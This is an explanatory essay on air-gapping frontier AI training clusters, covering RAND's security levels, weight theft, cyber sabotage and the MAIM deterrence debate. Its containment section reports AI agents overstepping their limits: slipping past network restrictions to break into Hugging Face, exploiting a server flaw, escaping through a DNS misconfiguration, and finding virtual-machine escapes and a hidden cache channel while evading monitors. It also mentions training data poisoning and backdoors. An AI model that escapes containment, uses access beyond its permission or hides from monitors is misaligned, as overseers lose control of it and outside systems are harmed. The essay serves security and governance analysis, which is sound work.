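# Air-gapping frontier AI training clusters: protection against theft and immunity to cyber sabotage

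## Training clusters, theft, sabotage and deterrence

A frontier training cluster is the set of linked AI chips, in one or more data centers, on which a developer trains its most capable models. Air-gapping the cluster means removing every network connection between it and the outside, so data gets in or out only on physical media or by some other controlled transfer. The usual reason is to make the trained model harder to steal. An air gap also makes the project harder for foreign governments to watch or disrupt, and some proposals for avoiding conflict between AI powers rely on those governments being able to do both.

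If a state disconnects its largest training cluster from outside networks, a rival that learns of this cannot tell the motive from the disconnection alone. The state's government, if it comments at all, will cite the risk of theft, and it may be telling the truth. The government may also be preparing a rapid bid for a decisive lead in AI and want to prevent other states from interrupting it. Suspicion could do harm even without firm evidence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rumors of a fortified AI project can be enough to make a rival fear the worst.

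In practice, governments and companies also have mixed motives. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it calls for high-security computing facilities and offers companies partnerships to secure their AI against global threats. It also directs departments to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. That last instruction concerns systems in military use, not training runs, but a foreign analyst would find both protection and immunity to interference in the same document. OpenAI had a different motive when it announced in October 2026 that it would train its frontier models with no internet access. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company wanted to keep its unreleased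 models from taking unapproved actions online.

### What a training cluster contains

The chips are graphics processors (GPUs) or similar accelerators, packed into servers and racks. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a 150-megawatt data center that forms part of a one-gigawatt cluster. It has GPU servers, ordinary CPU servers for processing data, high-performance storage, and two networks. The back-end network connects the accelerators to one another, because a training run splits one computation across thousands of chips that must keep exchanging partial results. The other network connects the servers to storage and everything else they need.

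Training datasets can reach petabyte scale (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026). The storage system also holds checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The software saves these at intervals so that a crash does not erase the whole run's progress. Since the weights are enough to run the model on other hardware, a thief who gets into the storage system does not need to break into the chips.

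Management software coordinates the servers in a training cluster. In the 504-GPU cluster that *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes, a central manager schedules jobs and sends commands to a small program on each server, while another layer restarts training automatically after a failure. Frontier clusters are far larger but need the same work done, and an intruder who gains control of the central manager can stop a training run or quietly interfere with it.

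A training cluster also cannot run without its substation and cooling pumps, and its location is known. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) cites researchers from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, who estimate that Project Rainier, the Anthropic-Amazon site in Indiana, has a direct power draw of 751 megawatts. The OpenAI-Oracle Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts. A single rack of accelerators can use 30 to 250 kilowatts, and above 100 kilowatts it needs liquid cooling because air is no longer enough.

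### What crosses the boundary

Training data, code, software updates and replacement hardware normally go into a cluster. Logs, measurements and research results come out, as do finished weights, since developers usually serve customers from other machines.

Data flowing in either direction carries risk. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) draft requirements for Security Level 5, the highest level defined by the research organization RAND, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. They want developers to protect a model's inputs because an attacker could use them to poison the model or plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a later trigger sets off. They also want developers to protect its outputs because a rival could distill the model by training an imitation on its answers. They say outside data needs screening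 much as hardware components do, but concede that current screening methods are not good enough against sophisticated adversaries.

Connections used for routine tasks such as logging can also be a security risk. After models under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI cut back the connections from its training and testing environments but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack the remaining services. In almost every one, the agents found flaws that gave them limited internet access, Business Standard reported. Such flaws do not necessarily let an intruder in, but a developer who believes that only logs can leave the cluster may be wrong.

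### Theft, espionage and sabotage

The things a rival might try to do to a cluster differ in what has to cross this boundary.

A thief has to move data out of the cluster, and model weights take up a lot of space. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND study by Nevo and colleagues from which the security levels come, treats weights as the combined product of computing power, processed data and algorithmic improvements. It adds, in a passage reproduced in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), that in some cases, though not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, and a thief gets the capabilities without doing the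 research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, though research suggests that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

Algorithmic secrets are also worth stealing, and they are small. A training method may fit in a few pages or in the memory of an engineer who changes employers. Even if a limit on outbound data meant that two terabytes would take years to copy out, such a secret could get through in a second.

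Espionage requires information about a project's progress, its developers' intentions and the systems it depends on. A few messages may be enough to reveal this, and they need not come from the cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one undisclosed software flaw in Slack, the workplace chat program, or in the iPhone is enough to spy on the AI projects of most companies. If they are right, a developer could air-gap every chip it owns and still leave its plans readable on its employees' phones.

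To sabotage a training run, an attacker needs a way to influence the cluster. Covert sabotage is hidden interference that makes a run fail or turn out worse than it should. The saboteur might corrupt training data or weights, or interfere with the software that handles faulty GPUs. This can be mistaken for ordinary trouble, since chips fail often enough for operators to automate the recovery, and a disappointing result may simply come from a bad run. The attacker may need to insert very little. Help Net Security cites research in which the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model was nearly constant, regardless of the size of the training set. It is less clear how badly a handful of samples could damage a frontier model, and the Maryland and Sandia researchers left poisoning out of their calculations for later work. A covert saboteur also needs some espionage, both to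 learn what to corrupt and to find out afterwards whether it worked.

An overt cyberattack openly halts the cluster or the power and cooling it depends on. The attacker needs much less finesse because it doesn't have to hide the attack. If it can get into the controls of a nearby power plant, it may not have to enter the training network at all. A kinetic attack destroys the cluster physically, with a missile or a bomb, and requires the attacker to know only the cluster's location.

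Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, makes the same main distinction in older terms. An attack is passive if it tries to learn or use information without affecting the system, and active if it tries to alter the system or its operation. Theft and espionage are therefore passive, and sabotage is active. Writers on AI strategy do not always separate the two. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues place stolen weights and spoiled training runs on the same rung of their escalation ladder. The difference matters a good deal when judging a network, because a thief moves terabytes out while a saboteur may send only a few commands in. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) has separate entries for securing weights and securing algorithmic secrets, and separate questions on resisting covert and overt sabotage. Its example of a defense against overt sabotage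 is a data center in a bunker, which would not protect against a poisoned dataset.

### Air gaps and firewalls

Shirey defines an air gap as a separation between two systems that have no physical connection, where data moves between them only manually, under human control. In his example, a person carries a disk across a room from one computer to another.

A firewall sits on a live connection and applies rules about which traffic may pass, so an outsider can send data to it at any time and look for a mistake in the rules or a flaw in the device. One success may be enough. An air gap removes that connection, so an attacker has to get something onto the disk that carries data across the gap, recruit the person carrying it, or tamper with equipment before it arrives. These attacks are possible, but they are slower than an attack over a live connection and usually expose somebody to arrest. Thiergart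 and colleagues build on US government controls that list firewalls among the interfaces through which a system may connect to outside networks, but their draft forbids any outside connection for the network that holds a developer's most sensitive work.

A data diode, a device that lets data pass in one direction only, lies between the two. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) includes diodes in its design for facilities that run finished models and do no training. A diode that only lets data in prevents a thief from sending data out over that link, but a saboteur can still use the link to get in. Reversing the diode has the opposite effect.

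People use the term "air-gapped" more loosely than Shirey does. The network in the draft SL5 standard can span several distant sites joined by encrypted links, so the gap surrounds the whole network and not each building. The network contains weight enclaves, which are further isolated networks that hold the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also call these enclaves air-gapped, though they allow code to go in and answers to come out over a connection with a hardware limit on outbound data. That boundary is not an air gap by Shirey's definition, because the transfers run automatically. A government that announces an air-gapped cluster could mean either arrangement, and a saboteur's chances in the two are quite different.

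### Two meanings of denial

In deterrence theory, a defender deters by "denial" when it makes an attack so unlikely to succeed that the attacker does not attempt it. For a training cluster, the defender is the developer or the state behind it, and it deters by hardening, which means taking any digital or physical measure that makes the project more difficult to disrupt.

The other meaning comes from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable the projects behind them. They would start with covert sabotage and, if that failed, move to overt cyberattacks and perhaps missiles.

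In that scheme, the developer is instead the party that others want to deter. They would deny it the capability by wrecking the project meant to produce it. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, has urged Washington to prepare for this kind of denial in case China reaches human-level AI first, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

An air gap supports denial by hardening but hinders denial by sabotage. A state could still attack the cluster with missiles, but it would lose many of the covert options, which carry the least risk of starting a war.

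Whether a developer could protect against theft without this side effect depends partly on which property of the system it tries to protect. Security engineers usually distinguish confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (they cannot alter it) and availability (they cannot stop the system from working). A cluster with only confidentiality would resist theft but remain vulnerable to sabotage. RAND's stated aims for its design are confidentiality and integrity. Thiergart and colleagues aim for all three, and say that hostile states have reason to acquire advanced AI or to prevent their rivals from acquiring it. However, their building requirements vary, with one set of rules for operators worried mainly about stolen weights and keys, and another for those also worried about sabotage. The purpose of an air gap might therefore show in how a facility is built, though presumably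 in details that satellites cannot detect.

Some people want developers to isolate their clusters because they see theft as the pressing danger. Others want states to leave clusters open to sabotage by rivals, to deter anyone from racing for dominance. Still others want to prevent sabotage entirely, by physical as well as digital means. They disagree partly about values, but evidence can settle or at least narrow much of the disagreement. How much does an air gap protect against insiders, tampered hardware and attacks on the power supply outside it? Can engineers build a network that keeps weights in but still lets a rival sabotage the training run? If so, how could the rival verify that the network works as its owner claims without learning enough to steal from it? And if cyber sabotage stopped working, would the rival accept the outcome, bargain or attack with missiles?

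## The case for isolating training clusters

Security specialists usually propose isolation to prevent theft, because a thief can gain a lot for little effort. RAND's 2024 study of model weights, which introduced the five security levels, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture and computers to run it on. RAND estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

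A company can cancel a stolen password, but it can't recall model weights that somebody has copied to a disk abroad. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models, from Meta and Mistral, turned up online, so neither case shows a foreign state breaking in. The lack of any publicly confirmed theft of weights is only mildly reassuring. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, though outsiders can't check that claim.

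Theft also removes the developer's control over how people use the model. While the developer runs the model, it can watch for misuse, block requests and cut off users. It can't do any of this with a copy on a thief's hardware, and a little more training can stop that copy from refusing dangerous requests. People who worry mainly about terrorists using AI to build weapons therefore have as much reason to want secure weights as people who worry about China.

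RAND also concentrated on weights because it thought developers could realistically protect them. Weight files are large, which makes copying easier to notice, and most people who use a model never need to read the whole file. The architecture is harder to contain, and much training data comes from public sources. RAND deliberately excluded the integrity and availability of models from the study. Its list of attacks omits poisoned training data because poisoning is unlikely to help anyone steal weights. The framework behind most current proposals for isolation therefore doesn't address whether states should be able to sabotage one another's training runs.

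### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff, security specialists from industry and senior staff at AI companies. From these interviews and published sources, it compiled 38 "attack vectors" for stealing weights, ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered equipment and military takeover. It included an attack only if there was evidence that someone had carried it out, several experts described secret cases, or most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely.

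The experts then estimated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each attack against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND sorted attackers into five categories by the resources they could put into one operation, and defined a security level to match each category.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough limit of one operation | Example of added protection for weights |
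|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Encryption and a log of who opens the files |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Storage on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or an employee with access | Software interfaces that make copying difficult |
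| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Separate storage with a few controlled connections |
| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network |

Each security level (SL) includes the protections of the levels below it. The most capable states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 addresses. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably beyond amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that has defended itself only against criminals may never have prepared for them.

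The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought SL3 was already enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND therefore defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. Nobody had built one to test, and RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

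RAND asks for complete isolation at the top level because it does not think off-the-shelf products and standard practices can currently protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The main difficulty is the zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Capable states keep a supply of these. Researchers reported 21 high-severity flaws over nine years in OpenSSL, one of the main programs for encrypting internet traffic, and attackers often find such flaws years before anyone reports them. Defenders have to assume that any software reachable from outside contains more unreported flaws.

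RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd on persistent attackers: "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail." The attack surface is everything an outsider can reach and try to break. On this view, a developer gains more by removing services from an attacker's reach than by repeatedly inspecting them for mistakes, and disconnecting the network puts the most services out of reach.

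Air-gapping does not prevent every attack. The 38 attacks RAND lists include digital access to air-gapped networks, and employees can still be bribed. SL5 therefore also requires supervision of everyone who enters, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information, and eight independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

### Building for 2028

A developer can't build such a facility in the month it discovers it needs one. This is the main argument of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. In their draft standard for the group, Thiergart and colleagues assume the most capable attacker that RAND describes, with up to $1 billion to spend on a single operation.

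They also expect the developer that needs this protection to be close to fully automating its own AI research. Such a company would profit increasingly from using its best model internally and less from selling access to it. That makes isolation easier, since the model has fewer outside users to serve. Rival states would also have a stronger motive to steal the model or stop the project.

The group wants frontier AI infrastructure to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, not to disconnect everything now. The first draft of the standard therefore covers only the things that take years to prepare.

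Secure buildings take a long time to prepare. The draft adapts the rules for US government rooms that hold classified intelligence, including shielding against radio emissions that could reveal what the equipment is doing. Chips may take even longer. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect weights even when an attacker controls the server around them or has physical access to the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial manufacturers generally do not design against physical attack. An AI company that wants stronger protection has to persuade the manufacturer before the chip's design is finished. Companies may also need government help to vet their staff, which could require new legal powers.

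The timetable rests partly on forecasts by AI companies. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a similar prediction from Anthropic's chief executive, and both companies have commercial reasons to sound confident. The case for preparing early can still hold if those dates are somewhat wrong, because a secure building finished in 2028 would still be useful in 2031. It is weaker against the objection that the money would be wasted if automated researchers never arrived, or if SL5 failed to stop the states it was designed to stop. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the present path, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 does.

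### Secrets that people carry

Disconnecting a cluster does less to protect the methods used to train the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, applies the earlier framework to these methods. It defines "algorithmic insights" as techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months.

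Unlike a stolen model, which is useful immediately, a stolen training method is useful only to someone with chips, data and engineers. But that person can apply it to every model they train afterwards, so for a state with large clusters of its own, the method could be worth more than the weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts at a May 2025 workshop and listed 44 ways to steal such insights. Six are new to the framework, including reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder, drawing secrets out in conversation, and approaching former employees. Participants considered human intelligence, which includes recruiting staff and getting them to talk, the most serious threat. Some attacks, such as exploiting exposed passwords or former employees, looked feasible even for amateurs. Participants also pointed out that an overheard phone call could leak something as valuable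 as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models.

The study includes five levels of protection for insights, parallel to those for weights. Air-gapped networks for sensitive work appear at the fourth level, one level before weights must be completely isolated. Many of the other measures apply to researchers. At the fourth level, they would report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and work remotely only from approved fixed locations. At the fifth, they could not work on protected insights remotely at all, and might have to live on site. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, the groups among which the company divides its secrets. That would be awkward in AI research, where people often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

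The experts mostly accepted that these restrictions would be effective and costly, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Those from traditional cybersecurity doubted the value of some physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say which secrets warrant these restrictions, but they make it hard to believe that an air gap around the chips is enough. If a company isolates its cluster but lets researchers discuss their work at home, on laptops and at conferences, it may protect its current model but still let a rival learn how to build the next one.

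### Keeping the model inside

Another reason to isolate a cluster is to stop the AI system itself from escaping or acting on the outside world. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that sabotages research or copies itself out of the network as a kind of insider threat. They think defenses against hostile states would cover much of this danger, although their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

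In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend air-gapping for containment but oppose hardening AI projects against sabotage by rival states. These positions are hard to combine because an air gap also hinders sabotage.

A model could escape control by copying its own weights to outside computers, though any measure that slows a human thief should also slow the model. But a model could also leave its weights in place and use a connection to break into other systems. This may take only a few short commands, which could easily pass through a link too slow for stealing weights. Containing a model therefore requires stricter separation than protecting against theft does.

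Most of the 2026 incidents involved models acting through a connection. In July, OpenAI's test agents got past network restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that the agents had compromised four services in total. Cybersecurity experts told Alspach that companies might need fully air-gapped environments to test models with the strongest hacking abilities.

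Anthropic found less serious cases among its own models. In one, a Claude model encountered an error in a scientific tool on a university's website, found a flaw in a script and used it to run commands on the server. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company said the newly identified cases had minimal real-world impact.

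OpenAI had already removed live internet access from frontier models in training when it had another escape on September 20. A model got out by exploiting a configuration mistake in the DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement describing the escape.

None of these accounts describes a model copying out its own weights, so they are weak evidence about that danger. They are much stronger evidence against relying on filters, because OpenAI's agents twice found a way past controls on a live network. Before 2026, a company could postpone containment as a problem for future models, but companies were already training and testing the models in these accounts.

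### What isolation costs

Strict security slows ordinary engineering. At SL4, RAND suggests a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone approves a change to the code that handles weights, so that several people have time to spot a malicious one. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail RAND's security review because it depends on so many other packages. The developer would have to secure all that software or write its own. At SL5, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical failure.

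RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these. Some insisted that a company could not secure its weights without cutting access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. RAND thinks better interfaces could ease the conflict by letting researchers work with a model without being able to copy it.

Isolation has already slowed research at OpenAI. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that some workloads were still waiting to move to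 more secure environments late that month. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, was also on hold. OpenAI wanted more evidence about its models' behavior before starting that run, so isolation accounts for only part of the delay.

Training can depend on the outside world because developers want their newest models to browse websites and operate software, which models learn by practicing. OpenAI built an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages in which models can search, browse and use applications. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation." If so, losing live access hinders training less than one might expect. But OpenAI had resumed frontier training only three weeks before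 its announcement, and it was judging its own work. Isolation also slows the arrival of fresh data, because the draft SL5 standard requires anything from outside to wait in a separate staging area for automated screening and human review.

Isolation could also restrict where a company trains. Thiergart and colleagues require each weight enclave to stay within a single facility, and anything too large for its limited outbound connection has to travel on encrypted physical media. Sites that train one model together normally exchange updates continually over fast links. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites could instead train separately and exchange updates once a day on physical media, but they call this speculative and acknowledge that training across distant sites may prove infeasible. In that case, a developer that couldn't get enough electricity in one place would have to choose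 between a smaller training run and weaker isolation.

An air gap is most awkward for a commercial developer after training, because selling access to a model requires putting its weights on machines that answer customers over the internet. RAND makes an exception to complete isolation for this purpose. It recommends developing a specialized device, similar to those that protect cryptographic keys, that could run a model without releasing its weights. Until developers have such a device, each release puts copies of the weights outside the isolated network, and a thief can target the least protected one. An air gap around a training cluster therefore gives the most protection to a model that the company has not yet released or that it keeps for its own use.

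Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company will lose ground if it invests heavily in security and its competitors don't. The company also bears only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state steals or corrupts its model. Nevo concludes that market incentives will not produce enough security and that the US government has to help.

### What developers and governments do now

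In 2025 Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against a top-priority operation by a leading state. Companies' published plans did not call for that much security either. For models that could substantially help someone cause a mass casualty event, Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which by RAND's definition would not stop organized criminals or a disloyal employee. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures for models that significantly raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. These are Nevo's readings of the companies' 2025 safety frameworks, and both companies may protect their models better than they promised.

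Nevo wants the US government to begin with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them from scratch. It would then build full-scale SL5 data centers at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and operate them in partnership with companies, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. The White House's June 2026 memorandum also calls for high-security computing facilities.

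The companies' most visible changes since then have been for containment. OpenAI took frontier training offline and had AI agents attack its own defenses. According to its statement of October 23, 2026, the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. They did find previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape the virtual machines that separate agents from the underlying computer, and a hidden way to communicate through a processor's memory cache. OpenAI says it used the results to strengthen its defenses, and that such tests now help determine whether frontier training can go ahead. Because OpenAI kept some connections for logging and authentication, its training environment is not air-gapped in Shirey's sense.

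Anthropic announced narrower restrictions on October 9. The Tribune reports that the company limited live internet access across its internal evaluations and moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them. It is also removing or repairing training environments that reward models for getting around limits on their tools.

Both companies leave open the possibility of reconnecting. Anthropic's restrictions apply until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, and OpenAI intends to stay offline until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access." Engadget notes that OpenAI did not say what those improvements would be. A developer that had disconnected its cluster to prevent theft would need a different reason to reconnect, since a model's good behavior doesn't stop foreign hackers from stealing its weights.

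## The case for leaving clusters open to sabotage by rival states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that completely shutting foreign states out of training clusters, as advocates of SL5 security want to do, would make the world more dangerous. They argue that a state unable to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance would have to accept the result or stop the project by more violent means. In their proposal, MAIM, they predict that states will threaten one another's AI projects anyway, and they recommend keeping those projects vulnerable enough for the threats to work.

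### Why a bid for dominance invites sabotage

The prediction rests on how valuable superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual work, would be to a state that has it alone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect such a state to develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, perhaps including some that undermine nuclear deterrence. A weaker country can live with most military disadvantages, but it might not survive this one. It would also be in danger if the leading state lost control of its AI, so it has a reason to intervene whichever outcome it expects. Promises don't help much. In the paper's example, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

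Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, point out that the US and China are probably only months apart in AI, so a decisive advantage looks unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a few months could be enough for a state that starts an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without humans. Each generation of models would help build a better one, widening the gap while the rival still depended on human researchers.

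The case for sabotage depends heavily on this step. If automated research speeds up progress only modestly, a country six months behind will stay roughly six months behind, and few governments would risk a war over that. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that companies are planning for a recursion, though both have a commercial interest in promoting AI. They add that a government can't stake its security on the companies being wrong. That seems reasonable, since a rival doesn't have to be certain of a recursion to prepare for one.

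Rivals must also be able to carry out the sabotage. A frontier project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025 that most AI companies had remarkably lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A state has less reason to start a project if it expects rivals to disable it before completion.

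The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disables the dangerous project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Their fairly modest standard for success is holding off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. Critics doubt that the threat would stop a determined state, but Hendrycks and Khoja think it would still be useful, because the state would have to spend money on defenses instead of research and might choose less provocative methods.

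### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rank the possible attacks by how provocative they are, so that a state can start with the least provocative and escalate only if it has to.

A state's campaign against a rival's AI project begins with espionage. Its intelligence agency finds out what the rival is training, where and how, which helps it decide whether an attack is justified and what to target. Covert sabotage comes next. An employee whom the agency has planted or blackmailed tampers with weights or training data, or hackers quietly degrade the training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If covert attacks fail, the state can launch overt cyberattacks on the data center's cooling or nearby power plants. The victim then knows it has been attacked and can probably guess by whom.

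The next step up is kinetic attacks on data centers, which Hendrycks and colleagues think states probably won't need. At the top, the state threatens things its rival values beyond AI, or moves up their existing military escalation ladder, which for nuclear powers can end in nuclear war.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build up their cyber weapons against AI projects so that they don't have to resort to missiles. Corrupting a training run injures no one, and if the public never hears about the attack, the victim's government doesn't face public pressure to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states to build large data centers far from cities, in case missiles are used anyway.

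But keeping an attack secret makes it less useful as a warning. If the developer mistakes sabotage for a bug, it fixes the bug and starts again, and its government learns nothing about the rival's resolve. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody can trace the attack. But they also want early attacks to signal growing discomfort, which works only if the victim notices them. A saboteur might therefore have to leave evidence on purpose, or have a diplomat hint at what happened, and lose some of the deniability that made a cyberattack attractive.

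States have sabotaged weapons programs before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear work, US-Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The Iranian and North Korean cases show that a state will do this without a declared war, but in both the attacker was far stronger than its target. China and the US are much closer to equals, and Barnett and Scher think destroying a data center would be a dramatic escalation from their current relations.

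Barnett and Scher also want to avoid large jumps in the severity of responses. Most of the options between spying and bombing are cyberattacks, so an air gap that stopped them would create such a jump.

### The ABM Treaty

The idea of staying vulnerable on purpose comes from the Cold War. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the US and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict their defenses against each other's nuclear missiles. The danger was that a country with a good missile shield could destroy most of its enemy's weapons in a surprise attack and then shoot down the few launched in reply. Knowing this, the enemy would be tempted to strike before the shield was ready. By leaving themselves open to retaliation, the two countries made a first strike less attractive to both.

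Hendrycks and colleagues compare hardening a training cluster to building a missile defense shield. A state that could protect its cluster from all interference could start using AI to recursively improve AI without fear of sabotage, and a rival that saw this coming would have to act before the hardening was complete. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to reach formal understandings not to fortify their AI projects.

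The analogy has limits, and Hendrycks and Khoja say they use the nuclear comparison for teaching and base their argument on the particular features of AI. A country that gives up a missile shield loses little besides protection from missiles, whereas network security also keeps out criminals and terrorists and helps contain models. Satellites could spot the large radars and launch sites that a shield needed, but they can't see whether a cluster is air-gapped. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI-assisted inspections to help verify this.

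The US withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defenses against smaller states and terrorists. Developers who harden their clusters against criminals could undermine MAIM in much the same way, even if they don't want to escape deterrence by a major power.

### Security against terrorists but not superpowers

Hendrycks and colleagues still want developers to protect weights against well-resourced terrorist groups and disloyal employees. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, the level meant for crime syndicates and insiders. Preventing the spread of dangerous AI is a separate part of their strategy, and they think rival states share an interest in it because terrorists with a powerful model would threaten them all. But they consider security against superpowers implausible, self-defeating and likely to raise the risk of escalation.

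Hendrycks and Khoja call protection against rival states implausible, partly because a 2024 RAND study suggests it would take years to build. They also argue that it could be self-defeating, because defending a project against everything a state might do would make it much less competitive. A state that hardened its project to win the race might therefore lose. The risk of escalation is a separate objection that would apply even if the security didn't make the project less competitive, and would be strongest if the security worked.

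Stopping insiders conflicts with the ladder, because an employee blackmailed into spoiling a training run is an insider too. If a company vets its staff, makes them work in pairs and limits what any one person can change, it will hinder both an employee who wants to sell weights to terrorists and one recruited by a foreign intelligence agency. It can't easily design these controls to stop only the first.

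### Hardening as evidence of intent

A state might ignore this advice and harden its project anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if it dismisses demands for transparency and negotiation, and keeps hardening even as other states escalate against it, those states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could justifiably consider "sober next steps." Hendrycks and Khoja don't specify these steps, but milder forms of pressure would by then have failed.

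The more often states with innocent aims harden their clusters, the weaker hardening is as evidence of aggression. As an invented example, suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is bidding for dominance, and that a state making such a bid would harden its clusters 90 percent of the time. If innocent states harden theirs 30 percent of the time, news of hardening should raise the government's estimate from 10 to 25 percent. If innocent states do so 80 percent of the time, the estimate should rise only to 11 percent.

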